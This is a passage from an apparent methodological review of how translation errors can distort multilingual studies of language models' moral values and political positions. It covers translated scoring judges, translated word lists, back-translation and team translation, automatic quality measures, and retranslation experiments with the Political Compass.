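The natural score appears on both sides, so a chance error in it would look like a pull or a drift. Using separate runs for the two sides avoids this, and would also have helped with the high-residue questions. Some items must have an English score far from 3, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows. An awkward English version of the same statements would be a useful control, because a drift towards the middle should appear there too.

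The hardest part would be finding pairs of phrases that are equally strong. A Swedish rater may well find *talar om mord* both more natural and graver than the alternative, and then no rewrite can make the wording more natural without also making it graver.

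## Translating the model's answers before scoring them

Even when a questionnaire is translated perfectly, translation during scoring can produce an artifact. The tools for interpreting free-text replies often work only or best in English, so some researchers translate the replies into English and give them to a judge, a language model that assigns each reply a score. Others translate the tool, such as a list of English words with moral scores, or train a classifier on translated examples. The scoring rule is part of the instrument, so a translation error at this stage is a translation artifact even though the tested model never receives the mistranslated text.

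### How one verb changes a score

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). A reply gets a 5 if it approves without reservation or presents the action as clearly necessary, and a 4 if it approves but adds caveats or conditions.

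Suppose the scenario is a curfew after a hurricane, and a model replies, "El gobierno debe imponer el toque de queda y revisarlo cada semana" ("The government must impose the curfew and review it every week"). The Spanish presents the curfew as necessary, so it should get a 5. If the English translation has "could" instead of "must", the weekly review reads like a condition, and the judge will probably give a 4.

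Samway and colleagues collected five replies per scenario from each model. If translation softened one of the five in this way, the average for that scenario would fall by 0.2. For a model that opposes the restriction, softening would raise the average, because "must not" (a 1) might become "should not" (a 2). Softened verbs therefore move scores towards the middle of the scale, while lost conditions move them towards the ends, as when "acceptable only if a court agrees" becomes "acceptable".

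One-point disagreements are common anyway. Two graduate students who scored 100 of the replies gave the same score to 56 and were within one point of each other on 95. Random disagreement mostly evens out over many replies, but a translation that regularly softens them would still shift the average score.

### A judge that reads translations

Samway and colleagues used eight languages and translated all non-English replies into English for the judge. To test this step, they had another model, Gemma 3 27B, score replies in both the original language and translation. They compared the two sets of scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and is 0 when the two are identical.

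The divergence was low for most combinations of model and language, but Zulu differed slightly. The English translations of Zulu replies had a higher average endorsement score than the originals, and more extreme scores. Samway and colleagues suspect that translation lost some information. Dropping the conditions in a reply would explain the extreme scores better than softening its verbs would. Gemma may also be poor at interpreting Zulu and have given the originals moderate scores for that reason, in which case the English scores would be more accurate. Deciding between these explanations would require Zulu speakers to score the same replies.

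In the main results, most models endorsed restrictions slightly more in Zulu than in English. Some of that difference may come from translating the replies. Translation is a weaker explanation for the larger shifts in Chinese and Hindi, since only Zulu stood out in the check. However, the check used Gemma as the judge, while the published scores come from GPT-4.1, which may score translated text differently.

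A low divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in the average, because the measure ignores the order of the scores. Suppose half of a model's replies score 4 and half score 5, and translation moves a tenth of all replies from 4 to 5. The divergence is about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rises by 0.1. If the lower half had scored 1 instead of 4, moving a tenth of all replies from 1 to 5 would give the same divergence but raise the average by 0.4.

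An effect of this size would matter for some comparisons. In a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights, the eleven models averaged 2.85 in English, 3.00 in Romanian and 3.39 in Chinese. A scoring error of 0.1 could account for most of the gap between English and Romanian, but less than a fifth of that between English and Chinese.

Comparing the two judges also can't reveal errors in the scenarios, which Google Translate had translated from English. In one scenario, surveillance cameras in a hurricane shelter deter crime, but the Romanian version has *determină* ("causes") instead of "deters". Both judges would score replies to the same faulty scenario, so even if they agreed perfectly, the Romanian score would still contain an artifact.

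### Translated word lists

A word list is simpler than a judge, since a program only has to look up each word and average the scores. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, built from crowdsourced judgements of English text, gives each word a probability for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it to study how models reason about moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated the list into the other five languages, checked the translations by back-translation, and scored each sentence of a model's reasoning with the list for its language.

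Translating a word back into English can confirm that the two words are possible equivalents, but the moral score still comes from English usage. Spanish *justo* is a correct translation of "fair" and translates back to it, but it also means "exactly", so *justo ahora* ("right now") would earn points for fairness. Scores can also be too low in inflected languages such as Russian, where a noun has many endings. A list that contains only the basic form will miss the others unless the program first reduces every word to that form.

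Translation can also merge entries. Suppose "loyal" has a loyalty score of 0.30 and "faithful" has one of 0.18. If both are translated into Spanish as *fiel*, that word needs a single score. The average, 0.24, is wrong for both English words, and there is no reason to think it describes how Spanish speakers use *fiel*.

Farid and colleagues found that the moral signal in Qwen-3.5-27B's reasoning was fairly strong and steady in English and Chinese but consistently weaker in Hindi. They conclude that the strength of moral language depends on the language of the response. A translated list that fits Hindi poorly would produce the same result. The strong Chinese signal shows that a translated list can produce high scores, but not that the Hindi list works equally well.

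Differences in how well the lists fit could also affect Farid and colleagues' second analysis, which used the dilemmas' word scores to predict whether models would call an act permissible. In Hindi, loyalty had a strong positive coefficient (+1.15) and sanctity a strong negative one (−1.58). If a translated list halves every word score while the models' decisions stay the same, the coefficients double, unless the researcher first puts the scores on a common scale. Large coefficients can therefore come from a weak word list rather than a strong moral influence.

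For dilemmas that people had annotated separately in each language, Farid and colleagues replaced the word scores with the annotators' moral questionnaire scores. With these scores, no moral foundation significantly predicted the models' decisions in Hindi. This is a good reason not to rely on the earlier result, although it doesn't prove that the word list caused that result, because the dilemmas changed as well as the predictor.

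A judge model avoids the gaps in a word list, but it can also be less accurate in some languages. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate how strongly each ethical theory figured in the reasoning. Measured against an expert's ratings, its average error was 0.07 on 20 English samples and 0.14 on 20 Hindi samples.

### Evidence that moral content survives

The most direct evidence for scoring translated answers comes from Skórski's study, in which classifiers detected moral content almost as well in Polish translations of English social media posts as in the originals. On the Reddit posts, the probability that a classifier ranked a post about sanctity above one without it was 0.766 in English and 0.765 in Polish. Authority had the largest drop on Reddit, from 0.801 to 0.785. It also had the largest drop of any moral foundation in a single collection, from 0.875 to 0.828 in tweets about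 the slogan "All Lives Matter".

Skórski attributes the authority gap to cultural differences in how Polish discourse expresses authority. This is hard to accept, because the Polish posts are translations of the same English posts and carry the English annotators' labels. The gap seems more likely to come from meaning lost in translation, or from a weaker representation of Polish in the model that turned the posts into numbers for the classifier. Even with the drop of 0.047, most of the signal remains.

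The study gives weaker support for scoring replies translated into English. Skórski translated posts from English into Polish and trained the Polish classifier on the translations, so the classifier could adapt to the translator's wording. A classifier trained on original English can't adapt in this way because its training data contains no translated text.

In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) studied translation into English. They trained classifiers to detect 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and concern for nature, in about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About 14% of the sentences were originally English, and the rest were machine-translated from eight other languages. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average F1 score across the 19 values. F1 combines the share of detections that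 are correct with the share of actual cases the classifier finds.

The classifier scored 0.320 on translated sentences and 0.254 on original English ones. Translation seemed to make values easier to detect, but the translated sentences also contained values more often: 54.4% had at least one, compared with 28.3% of the English sentences.

F1 tends to be higher when a value is more common, even if the classifier recognizes it equally well. Suppose a classifier finds half of all real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences. If 32 of 1,000 sentences express the value, the classifier finds 16 and wrongly flags about 19, for an F1 of 0.48. If only 16 express it, the classifier finds 8 and wrongly flags about 20, and F1 drops to 0.36.

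Yeste and Rosso therefore drew samples of translated sentences with the same number of values per sentence as the English ones. In three training runs, these matched samples scored 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 lower than the English originals. In two of the runs, the English score was within the range expected from the matched samples. Translation's apparent advantage was thus confounded by the amount of value content, which differed between the groups and also affected the score.

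The matched comparison showed no clear harm from translation, but it can't rule out a small loss. Yeste and Rosso note that the languages also differed in news outlets, topics and annotation teams. The classifier had also learned mostly from translated sentences, which may have helped it with translations. When Yeste and Rosso added word counts from LIWC-22, a psychological dictionary, the score rose by 0.010 on English originals and 0.004 on translations. The difference is within the noise, though we would expect it if translators sometimes replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym.

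The same confound can affect studies of model replies. If a model's Hindi replies take a clear position more often than its English ones, a judge may score the Hindi replies more accurately even if translation distorts them somewhat. Samway and colleagues kept the content fixed by scoring the same replies in the original and in translation.

### When translated scoring is safe enough

Translating a reply before classifying it as for or against a policy, or before identifying which value it mentions, is fairly safe if machine translation handles the language well, because topic words often provide most of the information needed. In Yeste and Rosso's study, the classifier detected concern for nature better than any other value, although only 2% of sentences expressed it. They attribute this result to the value's distinctive vocabulary. A classifier would probably give that label to both "We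 must protect the forests" and "we might protect the forests".

Ratings of strength are riskier, and the measures that support translated categories can stay the same when strength changes. Suppose a classifier gives two posts about care scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and two other posts 0.3 and 0.1. If translation halves every score, the posts about care still rank first, so Skórski's measure stays at its maximum of 1. But the average score falls from 0.45 to 0.225, and a researcher who counts every score above 0.5 as a case of care finds none instead of two.

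Researchers who need ratings of strength can have native speakers score a sample of the original replies on the English judge's scale. If the judge's scores average 0.1 higher than the native speakers', a cross-language shift of 0.5 is still mostly real, but a shift of 0.15 is too small to interpret with confidence. A separate sample for each model would be better than one for the whole language, because verbs softened in translation lower the scores of models that approve and raise the scores of models that object. For Zulu, where the two ways of judging already disagree, researchers should run this check before making any claim about how strongly a model endorses something.

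## Back-translation and other checks on translation quality

A researcher who can't read Zulu can't judge a Zulu questionnaire directly, and few teams include speakers of every language they test. In back-translation, a translator puts the translated version back into the source language, so the researcher can compare it with the original in a language they know.

People who use the method usually cite the psychologist Richard Brislin, who described it in 1970. It works like this:

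1. A translator produces the target version.
2. Another translator, who works independently and has not seen the original, translates the target version back.
3. The researcher compares the result with the original, item by item.
4. Where the meanings differ, the translators revise the target version and repeat the process until the two texts match.
5. Speakers of the target language try out the questionnaire before the actual study.

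Researchers don't always repeat the back-translation (step 4). Haavisto and Welsch (2024), in *Questionnaires for Everyone*, describe two recent Finnish adaptations that were back-translated only once. Cost is one likely reason, since researchers can't know in advance how many translators they will need to reach agreement. The word "back-translated" in a paper can therefore mean several rounds with independent translators or a single pass through Google Translate.

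### Four translations put to the test

The table applies back-translation to four translations from earlier sections. The back-translations are guesses at what a competent translator would write.

| Original | Target version | Likely back-translation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being "wealthy" is important | The word for "healthy" | "healthy" | The researcher catches the error |
| Give a number from 1 to 5 | German "von 1 und 5" ("of 1 and 5") | "from 1 to 5" | The error disappears |
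| "Strongly agree" | French *fortement d'accord* | "strongly agree" | An odd phrase passes |
| "Strongly agree" | French *tout à fait d'accord* | "completely agree" | A good phrase looks wrong |

Back-translation works well for errors like "healthy", where a competent translator has no reason to write anything else. But the intended meaning of the German instruction is obvious, so the back-translator will probably write correct English without noticing that the German is faulty. A more skilled back-translator may hide more errors of this kind.

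The two French labels are a bigger problem. A team that revises until the English texts match would replace the idiomatic label with the literal one, although Weijters and colleagues found that respondents choose labels more often when they sound familiar. The procedure can therefore make a good translation worse. The translation company cApStAn, which has a commercial interest in the subject, argues in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that literal versions tend to do well in back-translation but often make people with the same underlying value answer differently in the two languages. Translators also sometimes depart from the original on purpose, for example because a literal version would push respondents towards the socially acceptable answer, and the intended difference then shows up as a discrepancy in the back-translation.

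Some differences between translations disappear when the text is back-translated into English. cApStAn notes that formal and informal forms of address both become "you". Libovický's German prompt uses the polite form and the Czech one the familiar form, but a researcher who had only the back-translations could not detect this difference.

A correct translation can also change what a question tests. In cApStAn's example, an English test asks how many sides a hexagon has. If the target language calls a hexagon a "six-sided figure", the translated question contains its own answer, and a back-translator may well write "hexagon" again. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues found a case closer to value research in the French version of a multiple-choice test (*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The answer option "Wrong" was translated as *Faux*, which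 turns a moral judgement into a factual one. *Faux* can easily be translated back as "wrong", so back-translation may not reveal the change.

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017), a study in survey research, compared back-translations with the original and found that they exposed presumed flaws inconsistently. Behr also had native speakers check the translation itself. Their checks showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but had also raised many false alarms and missed many other problems.

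### One system in both directions

Back-translation depends on the two translators making different mistakes. When the same system translates in both directions, it may have learned a wrong pairing of words and apply it each way. If it uses a Hausa word for "terrorism" where the English has "crime", it may also translate that word back as "crime". Suppose that 10 of 100 items contain an error. If an independent translator would expose seven of them and the original system only three, the number of undetected errors rises from three to seven, while the check looks more reassuring. (These figures are invented.)

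A language model that translates back in the same conversation can also copy the original English wording from its context. *RealityTest* avoided this by using a separate call with no access to the original, and one of the researchers reviewed each result. However, if the same model translates in both directions, the errors still aren't independent.

The problem is worse when the translator is also one of the models under test, as in *RealityTest*, where Claude Opus 4.6 translated the survey materials, and in the study by Rystrøm and colleagues. The model may choose a phrase that it interprets as intended but that other models or people would interpret differently. Its back-translation will then look perfect, even though the other models answered a slightly different question.

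Back-translating with another company's model should help, although models trained on much of the same web text may make the same mistakes. A human back-translator is more independent, but anyone qualified to back-translate could also review the translation directly.

### Team translation

Survey researchers increasingly prefer to review the target version directly. Their standard procedure is now TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), which the European Values Study uses for new questions. When back-translation reveals a problem, the researcher has an English text that looks wrong but no better wording for the target version. In TRAPD, people who know both languages discuss the target version and have at least two independent drafts to choose from.

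Suppose one Spanish translator writes *lealtad* for "loyalty" and the other writes *fidelidad*. Both could come back into English as "loyalty", so back-translation would not reveal the difference. In a review meeting, the translators would have to explain their choices, and someone would probably point out that *fidelidad* can suggest sexual faithfulness. The pretest may then reveal misreadings that every translator overlooked.

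Translators need to know what each item is for to make such choices well. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, summarize earlier advice to give translators example texts, information about the respondents and the type of interview, and a clear explanation of the concept behind each question. Pasting a list of statements into a translation program provides none of this information.

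Documentation does less to improve a translation than to help readers judge it. Behr and Zabal (2020), in *Documenting Survey Translation*, offer a framework for planning and recording translations, both for a team's own use and for publication. For language model studies, the record should at least include the full prompt in every language. In Aksoy's study, this alone would let readers judge the Spanish answer labels.

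TRAPD costs more, and a team can still agree on a poor phrase. It is also hard to compare TRAPD fairly with back-translation. In slides for a planned English–German experiment, Behr and Hanke (2019) warn that the outcome may depend more on the people than on the method, since a weak back-translator or a weak team could make either approach look bad. They therefore intended to use several translators and teams.

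Full team translation is rarely realistic for a study in 30 languages. In such a study, back-translation is a reasonable first filter for gross errors, as long as researchers don't treat a clean result as proof that the items are equivalent.

### Automatic measures

Software can check thousands of items at almost no cost. The simplest measures count the words that two texts share. Comparing a back-translation with the original, one can calculate:

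overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in original + words in back-translation)

The table uses an invented item, "It is always wrong to lie to a friend".

| Back-translation | Meaning | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| It is not always wrong to lie to a friend | Contradicts the original | 0.95 |
| It is often wrong to lie to a friend | Weaker | 0.89 |
| Lying to friends is never right | Nearly the same | 0.27 |

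The harmless paraphrase scores far lower than the two versions that would change a model's answer. Established measures such as BLEU also count matching sequences of words, but a single "not" breaks up only a few of these.

Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and the measure is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

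similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A multilingual embedding model can compare an English item directly with its translation, as in the English–Chinese dilemma study mentioned earlier. But each vector summarizes a whole sentence, so two sentences about lying to friends may have similar vectors even if only one condemns it. How similar depends on the embedding model. Before relying on the scores, researchers can test for this by deleting a "not" or replacing "must" with "should" in some good translations. If the altered versions still pass the similarity threshold, the measure can't reliably detect such errors.

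Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is from the source and target versions alone. Some systems learn this from human ratings, while others prompt a language model for a score from 0 to 100. Raters of ordinary translations may consider it a minor error to translate "must" as "should", but in a values item that can be the most important word. A single score also doesn't show where the problem is or whether it makes the item easier or harder to agree with.

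Error-span marking comes closest to what value research needs. An expert or a program marks the faulty words and assigns each error a type and a severity. The types that Thellmann and colleagues used include omissions, mistranslations and "under-translation", where the meaning has become too vague. A researcher can then judge how each marked phrase would affect the answer.

To find out how reliable automatic error marking is, Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators or linguists mark the errors in 225 DeepL translations of test questions, 25 in each of nine European languages. The team then compared these marks with those made by four language models and by xCOMET-XXL, a dedicated quality estimation system. Two marks counted as the same if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. The F1 score takes into account a system's wrong marks as well as its matches.

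| System | Share of the experts' marks found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 32% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 17% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 8% | 0.13 |

Even the best system missed more than half of the experts' marks. Some of these misses are only disagreements about where an error begins and ends. On another set of translations, each with one known error, Mistral-Large's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when its marks could extend a few words beyond the error. Each language also had only one expert, so nobody knows how well two would have agreed. But in individual cases, Thellmann and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning, which are the errors that matter most in a values item.

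The English originals also contained errors. One science question had "terrestrial plants" where it should have had "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeated the mistake. Another translation corrected an odd English phrase. A check that treats the source as correct would pass the German mistake and might flag the correction as an error.

### How much errors change test scores

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how much translation errors matter for accuracy. They used 651 translated questions from three tests and eight language models, and fitted this formula:

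P(correct) = logistic(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + controls)

T is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error, S is 1 if the English original has a fault, and E is 1 if the model solved the question in English. The controls account for differences between languages, tests and models. A faulty translation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points.

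GPT-5.2 marked the translations behind 63% of the analyzed answers as faulty, and accuracy on those answers was 6.8 points lower. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The ranking of the models would hardly have changed without the errors, since all of them lost accuracy.

These results are correlational. LLaMA-4 agreed poorly with the experts and with GPT-5.2, yet its marks were associated with a drop of similar size. Some of the questions it marked may be hard to translate for reasons that also make them hard to answer. The formula adjusts for each model's English result, which removes some of this effect but probably not all of it.

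The stable ranking offers only limited reassurance for value studies. If translation errors lower every model's French score by the same amount, the models keep their order, but each shows a shift between English and French that comes from the translation. An error in a values item can also raise one model's score and lower another's, which could change the ranking.

### Language models as assistants

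Language models can also suggest improvements to a translation. Haavisto and Welsch built a tool that uses DeepL to translate a questionnaire in both directions and GPT-4 to score the result and propose changes. In their first trial, ten people used it to translate a questionnaire about attitudes to technology into German. At least half of them rated their German no higher than 4 out of 7, but all seven translations in the analysis scored 100 out of 100 for quality, as did the validated German version.

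In the other trial, 20 people translated a ten-item personality questionnaire into Portuguese. Their versions averaged 99.75, compared with 97.56 for conventional translations of the same questionnaire into four other languages. Haavisto and Welsch conclude that the tool can help people produce translations similar in quality to conventional ones.

The scores are weak evidence for this, because GPT-4 both helped with the translations and graded them. Nearly every version also scored close to 100, so the scores barely distinguish good translations from excellent ones. One participant's comment is more informative. They had edited the second item to keep its original meaning, but the tool suggested going back to the machine translation, which meant something else. Accepting that suggestion would have distorted one item in a ten-item questionnaire.

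Metheney and Yehle used language models to warn of difficulties before anyone starts translating. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 282 survey questions, many of them from the World Values Survey and other international surveys, and asked for up to five aspects of each that would be hard to translate. The prompt specified Spanish speakers in Spain, Mandarin speakers in mainland China, or no audience. More than a third of the warnings concerned concepts that people in different places understand differently, such as "peers". Naming China made a warning about a sensitive topic 33 percentage points more likely.

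The models gave five warnings for every question, however simple, so the number of warnings can't be used to judge a question's difficulty. About 13% of the warnings were too vague or nonsensical to classify, and these tended to come late in the list. Metheney and Yehle did not fully assess whether the rest were accurate. Such a list could still give translators useful points to consider. It takes little effort to produce, and translators can ignore the bad warnings, whereas an unnecessary correction to a finished translation can do harm.

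### What value studies checked

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) turned questions from two surveys into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___". They measured whether three older models, including XLM-R, assigned a higher probability to "important" or "unimportant" in the gap. They used Google Translate to produce the versions in 13 languages.

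Native speakers then rated 26 of the sentences, about 10%, in six of the languages. The average score was 4.73 out of 5 for meaning and 4.64 for grammar, but Bengali scored only 4.04 for meaning. The seven languages without ratings include Tagalog, which had by far the smallest Wikipedia of the 13 and so may be one of the harder ones to translate by machine. Arora and colleagues concluded that most translations were high quality, which is fair for the languages they checked, with some doubt about Bengali.

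*RealityTest*, which studies whether chatbots admit to being AI, back-translated all its materials and also asked its 784 participants how easy the scenarios were to understand and whether any wording seemed awkward or confusing. Only 2.2% of responses indicated poor comprehension, with no significant difference between languages. But 18.9% of participants in Chinese and 13.3% in Hindi reported a high degree of awkwardness, compared with 6.7% to 9.0% in English, French and Spanish.

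The English group provides a baseline for these figures, because some people find fault even with an original text. The Chinese figures are higher by about ten points or more, though the translation may not account for all of the difference. Only half of the participants in the Chinese group gave Chinese as their primary language, and people who mostly use another language may be quicker to find a text confusing. A question about comprehension alone would not have shown the difference.

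Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used a far larger set of dilemmas in *Geometry of Values*, with 12,000 that set honesty, justice and autonomy against each other. They translated the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese with Google Translate and checked a small sample with back-translation and native speakers. They note that their results don't test whether the dilemmas have the same moral meaning in different cultures.

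Checks matter just as much for studies that find no effect of language, such as the one by Durmus and colleagues, because a translation artifact can cancel a real shift.

### Whether a high average rules out serious errors

Very different sets of ratings can have the same average. The Bengali score of 4.04 means that the 26 sentences lost about 25 points in total compared with a perfect result. This could happen if almost every sentence got a 4 for small blemishes, or if six sentences got the lowest possible rating, one got a 4 and the other 19 were perfect. A researcher could probably accept the small blemishes, but the six failures could reverse a finding.

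The sample may also miss serious errors. Arora and colleagues had 262 sentences in all. If ten of them contained a serious error in some language, a random sample of 26 would miss all ten about a third of the time.

Then there is the question of how much each item counts. One of the surveys, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions and calculates each of six cultural dimensions from four of them. The formula for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, is:

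power distance = 35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + constant

Here m₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on. If a chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and a mistranslation raises its answer to question 7 by one point, its power distance score rises by 35 points on an index that usually runs from about 0 to 100. The sample that native speakers rated included only three of the 24 Hofstede questions. Since no question belongs to more than one dimension, at least three of the six dimensions had no checked item.

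Large sets of dilemmas are less sensitive to single errors. In Agarwal and Choudhury's study, GPT-5-mini preferred honesty to justice in 56.8% of the English dilemmas and 64.5% of the Hindi ones. For translation alone to explain this gap, errors would have to change the choice in about 8% of the dilemmas, all in the same direction. A few isolated mistakes could not do that, but a slight mistranslation of a word that appears in hundreds of dilemmas could. It therefore makes sense to check the most frequent words and phrases in a large set first.

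For a short questionnaire, native speakers should read every item and answer label, and rate the strength of the wording separately from the general meaning. Reading 36 statements takes less than an hour per language. The researcher can then publish the lowest-rated items along with the average rating, and calculate the results with and without those items.

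## What happens to results when the translation is replaced

Checking a translation can reveal a faulty phrase, but not how much the phrase changed the score. A more direct test is to compare the model's results on different translations of the same questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this in the most detail, replacing the official Political Compass texts with machine translations. In a separate exercise, they reworded the official texts, including the English.

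### Official translations against DeepL

Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large) answered the 62 statements in English, Spanish and French, four times each. Comparing the three pairs of languages on two axes gives 30 shifts across the five models. DeepL then translated the English statements into Spanish and French, and the models answered those versions under the same settings.

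Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the questionnaire to find out which shifts depend on a handful of statements. For the economic axis, a program draws 18 statements at random from the 18 available, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculates the shift. It does this 10,000 times. A shift counts as robust here if the middle 90% of the results lie on one side of zero. This is a sensible guard against results that rest on two or three odd statements, but it doesn't protect against a fault that affects every item, such as an answer label that is too strong.

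With the official translations, 13 of the 30 shifts were robust, and 12 of those kept their direction and stayed robust with DeepL's versions. The other, Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish, shrank from −1.72 to −1.19 and was no longer robust. Six other shifts became robust, including the economic shifts between English and French for GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Qwen-2.5's economic shift between Spanish and French changed direction, from −0.31 to +1.06.

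The shifts under the two sets of translations correlate at 0.94 or higher for every axis and pair of languages. But each correlation is based on only five models, and GPT-3.5 is an outlier. Leaving it out lowers the correlation for the economic shift between English and Spanish from 0.94 to 0.79.

Measuring how far a score moves when only the translation changes is more informative. The table shows the average absolute change across the five models, calculated from the published shifts.

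| Language and axis | From English to the official version | From the official version to DeepL's |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, economic | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Spanish, social | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| French, economic | 1.81 | 0.63 |
| French, social | 2.02 | 0.37 |

On the social axis, the choice of translation matters fairly little. On the economic axis in Spanish, changing the translation shifts a model's position almost two thirds as far as changing the language does. Some of that shift is run-to-run noise, which affects an axis more when it has few statements.

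The shifts also change the models' order. The five models form ten pairs, and four or five of these (depending on the language and axis) reverse their English order in Spanish or French. Three economic and three social reversals occur with both Spanish translations, and three economic and four social reversals occur with both French ones. Some reversals mean little because the three OpenAI models have economic scores of −5.65, −5.68 and −5.71 in English, so almost any change would reorder them.

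### Rewording the English as well

The DeepL exercise does not change the English text. Both Spanish results are compared with the same English score, so a quirk in the English wording would affect both shifts equally. The rewording exercise addresses this with the English paraphrases described earlier. It also includes Spanish and French texts that DeepL translated into German and back in the same way, which changed 57 of the Spanish statements and 59 of the French ones.

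The table gives the economic shift from English to Spanish in all three exercises. Positive numbers mean the model is further right in Spanish, and an asterisk marks a robust shift.

| Model | Official texts | DeepL Spanish, original English | Both languages reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125* | +2.656* | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906* |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031* |
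| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469* |
| Mistral Large | −1.719* | −1.188 | −1.562* |

GPT-3.5's shift disappears when the English is reworded as well as the translation. The shift was large and robust in the first two exercises, and a second translation made it slightly larger.

The other language pairs suggest that GPT-3.5's English score changed, unless its Spanish and French scores happened to move together. Its difference between Spanish and French hardly moved (−2.656 with the official texts, −2.625 after rewording), while its shift from English to French fell from 4.78 to 2.59. The rest of the column fits this explanation. Rewording moved four models' English economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and four models' Spanish–English shifts moved left by 0.9 to 2.2 points. A researcher who retranslated only the Spanish text could therefore have kept finding GPT-3.5 further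 right in Spanish, however many translations they tried.

GPT-3.5's economic shift clearly depends on which English version it is compared with. But −0.031 is not necessarily the correct figure, because the earlier reservations about altered meanings and separate sessions also apply here.

The broader finding holds up better than this one number. After rewording, 11 of the 13 robust shifts keep their direction and stay robust, and five other shifts become robust. GPT-3.5's social shift from English to French is about as stable as any result in the study, at 4.18 with the official texts, 3.49 with DeepL's French and 3.82 after rewording.

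### Ten suspect statements and another test

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also looked for translation errors directly. Before examining any answers, they flagged ten of the 62 statements whose meaning differed between English and the official Spanish. These ten make up 16% of the questionnaire and account for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, so each contributed little more on average than the other statements did. Leaving them out did not reverse any of the four robust shifts between English and Spanish.

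This is good evidence that obvious mistranslations are not the main cause. But checking only the direction of a shift is a lenient test, since a shift could fall from 2.1 to 0.2 without reversing. Some of the statements that contributed most to the shifts also differ in meaning from the English, and the ten flagged statements only partly overlap with the largest contributors, so the audit may have missed some differences that mattered.

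The pattern changes with the questionnaire. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, another online political test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left economically in Spanish than in English. Of these three, only Mistral Large had also moved left on the official Political Compass. GPT-3.5's move to the right did not recur.

The IDRlabs results look more like those from the reworded Political Compass than those from the official one. In both the IDRlabs and reworded tests, the same three models move left and GPT-3.5 does not move right. One possible explanation is that some wording in the official English statements pulls several models to the left, making Spanish look further right than it should. With five models, the resemblance may well be a coincidence, but testing this explanation would only take a few careful English paraphrases by human writers.

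### Whether translation explains why studies disagree

Studies of political questionnaires disagree about how much language matters, and they also use different kinds of translation. If translation errors caused most of the reported differences, studies that used machine translation should find large shifts, and studies that used better translations should find small ones.

Helwe and colleagues used machine translations in 33 languages and also assigned the models nationalities. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the prompt language scattered a model's scores about two and a half times as far from its average position as changing the nationality did. Each language had only one machine translation, so that scatter includes the effect of any translation faults. A 2026 study by Nadeem and colleagues also found language differences, but it reused the same benchmark, so it isn't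 independent evidence about the translations.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) also found large differences between 14 languages, even though it used the official Political Compass text for each. All seven open models it tested differed significantly between languages on both axes. On the social axis, between 16 and 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly, depending on the model.

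These significance tests do little to rule out translation errors. Gurgurov and colleagues introduced each statement in 11 ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", but did not vary the statement itself. The tests appear to compare the spread over these introductions with the gaps between languages. If one Slovenian statement is mistranslated, all 11 Slovenian results contain the same error, and it shows up as a reliable difference between Slovenian and English. Adding more introductions would make that difference look even more reliable. The researchers list translation phrasing among the possible causes of the differences between languages.

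Unusable answers are another problem. Llama 3.1 8B produced an average of 27 in Spanish and 0.5 in English (the paper presents these figures as counts in one place and as percentages in another). Either way, the Spanish score is based on fewer statements than the English one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoided this by comparing only statements with valid answers in both languages.

Two studies that used the same official texts found opposite differences between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues report that English tended to give some of the most left-wing and libertarian scores. In the five-model study, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large were all further left and more libertarian in French than in English. Since the texts were the same, the opposite results must come from the models or from how the researchers prompted them.

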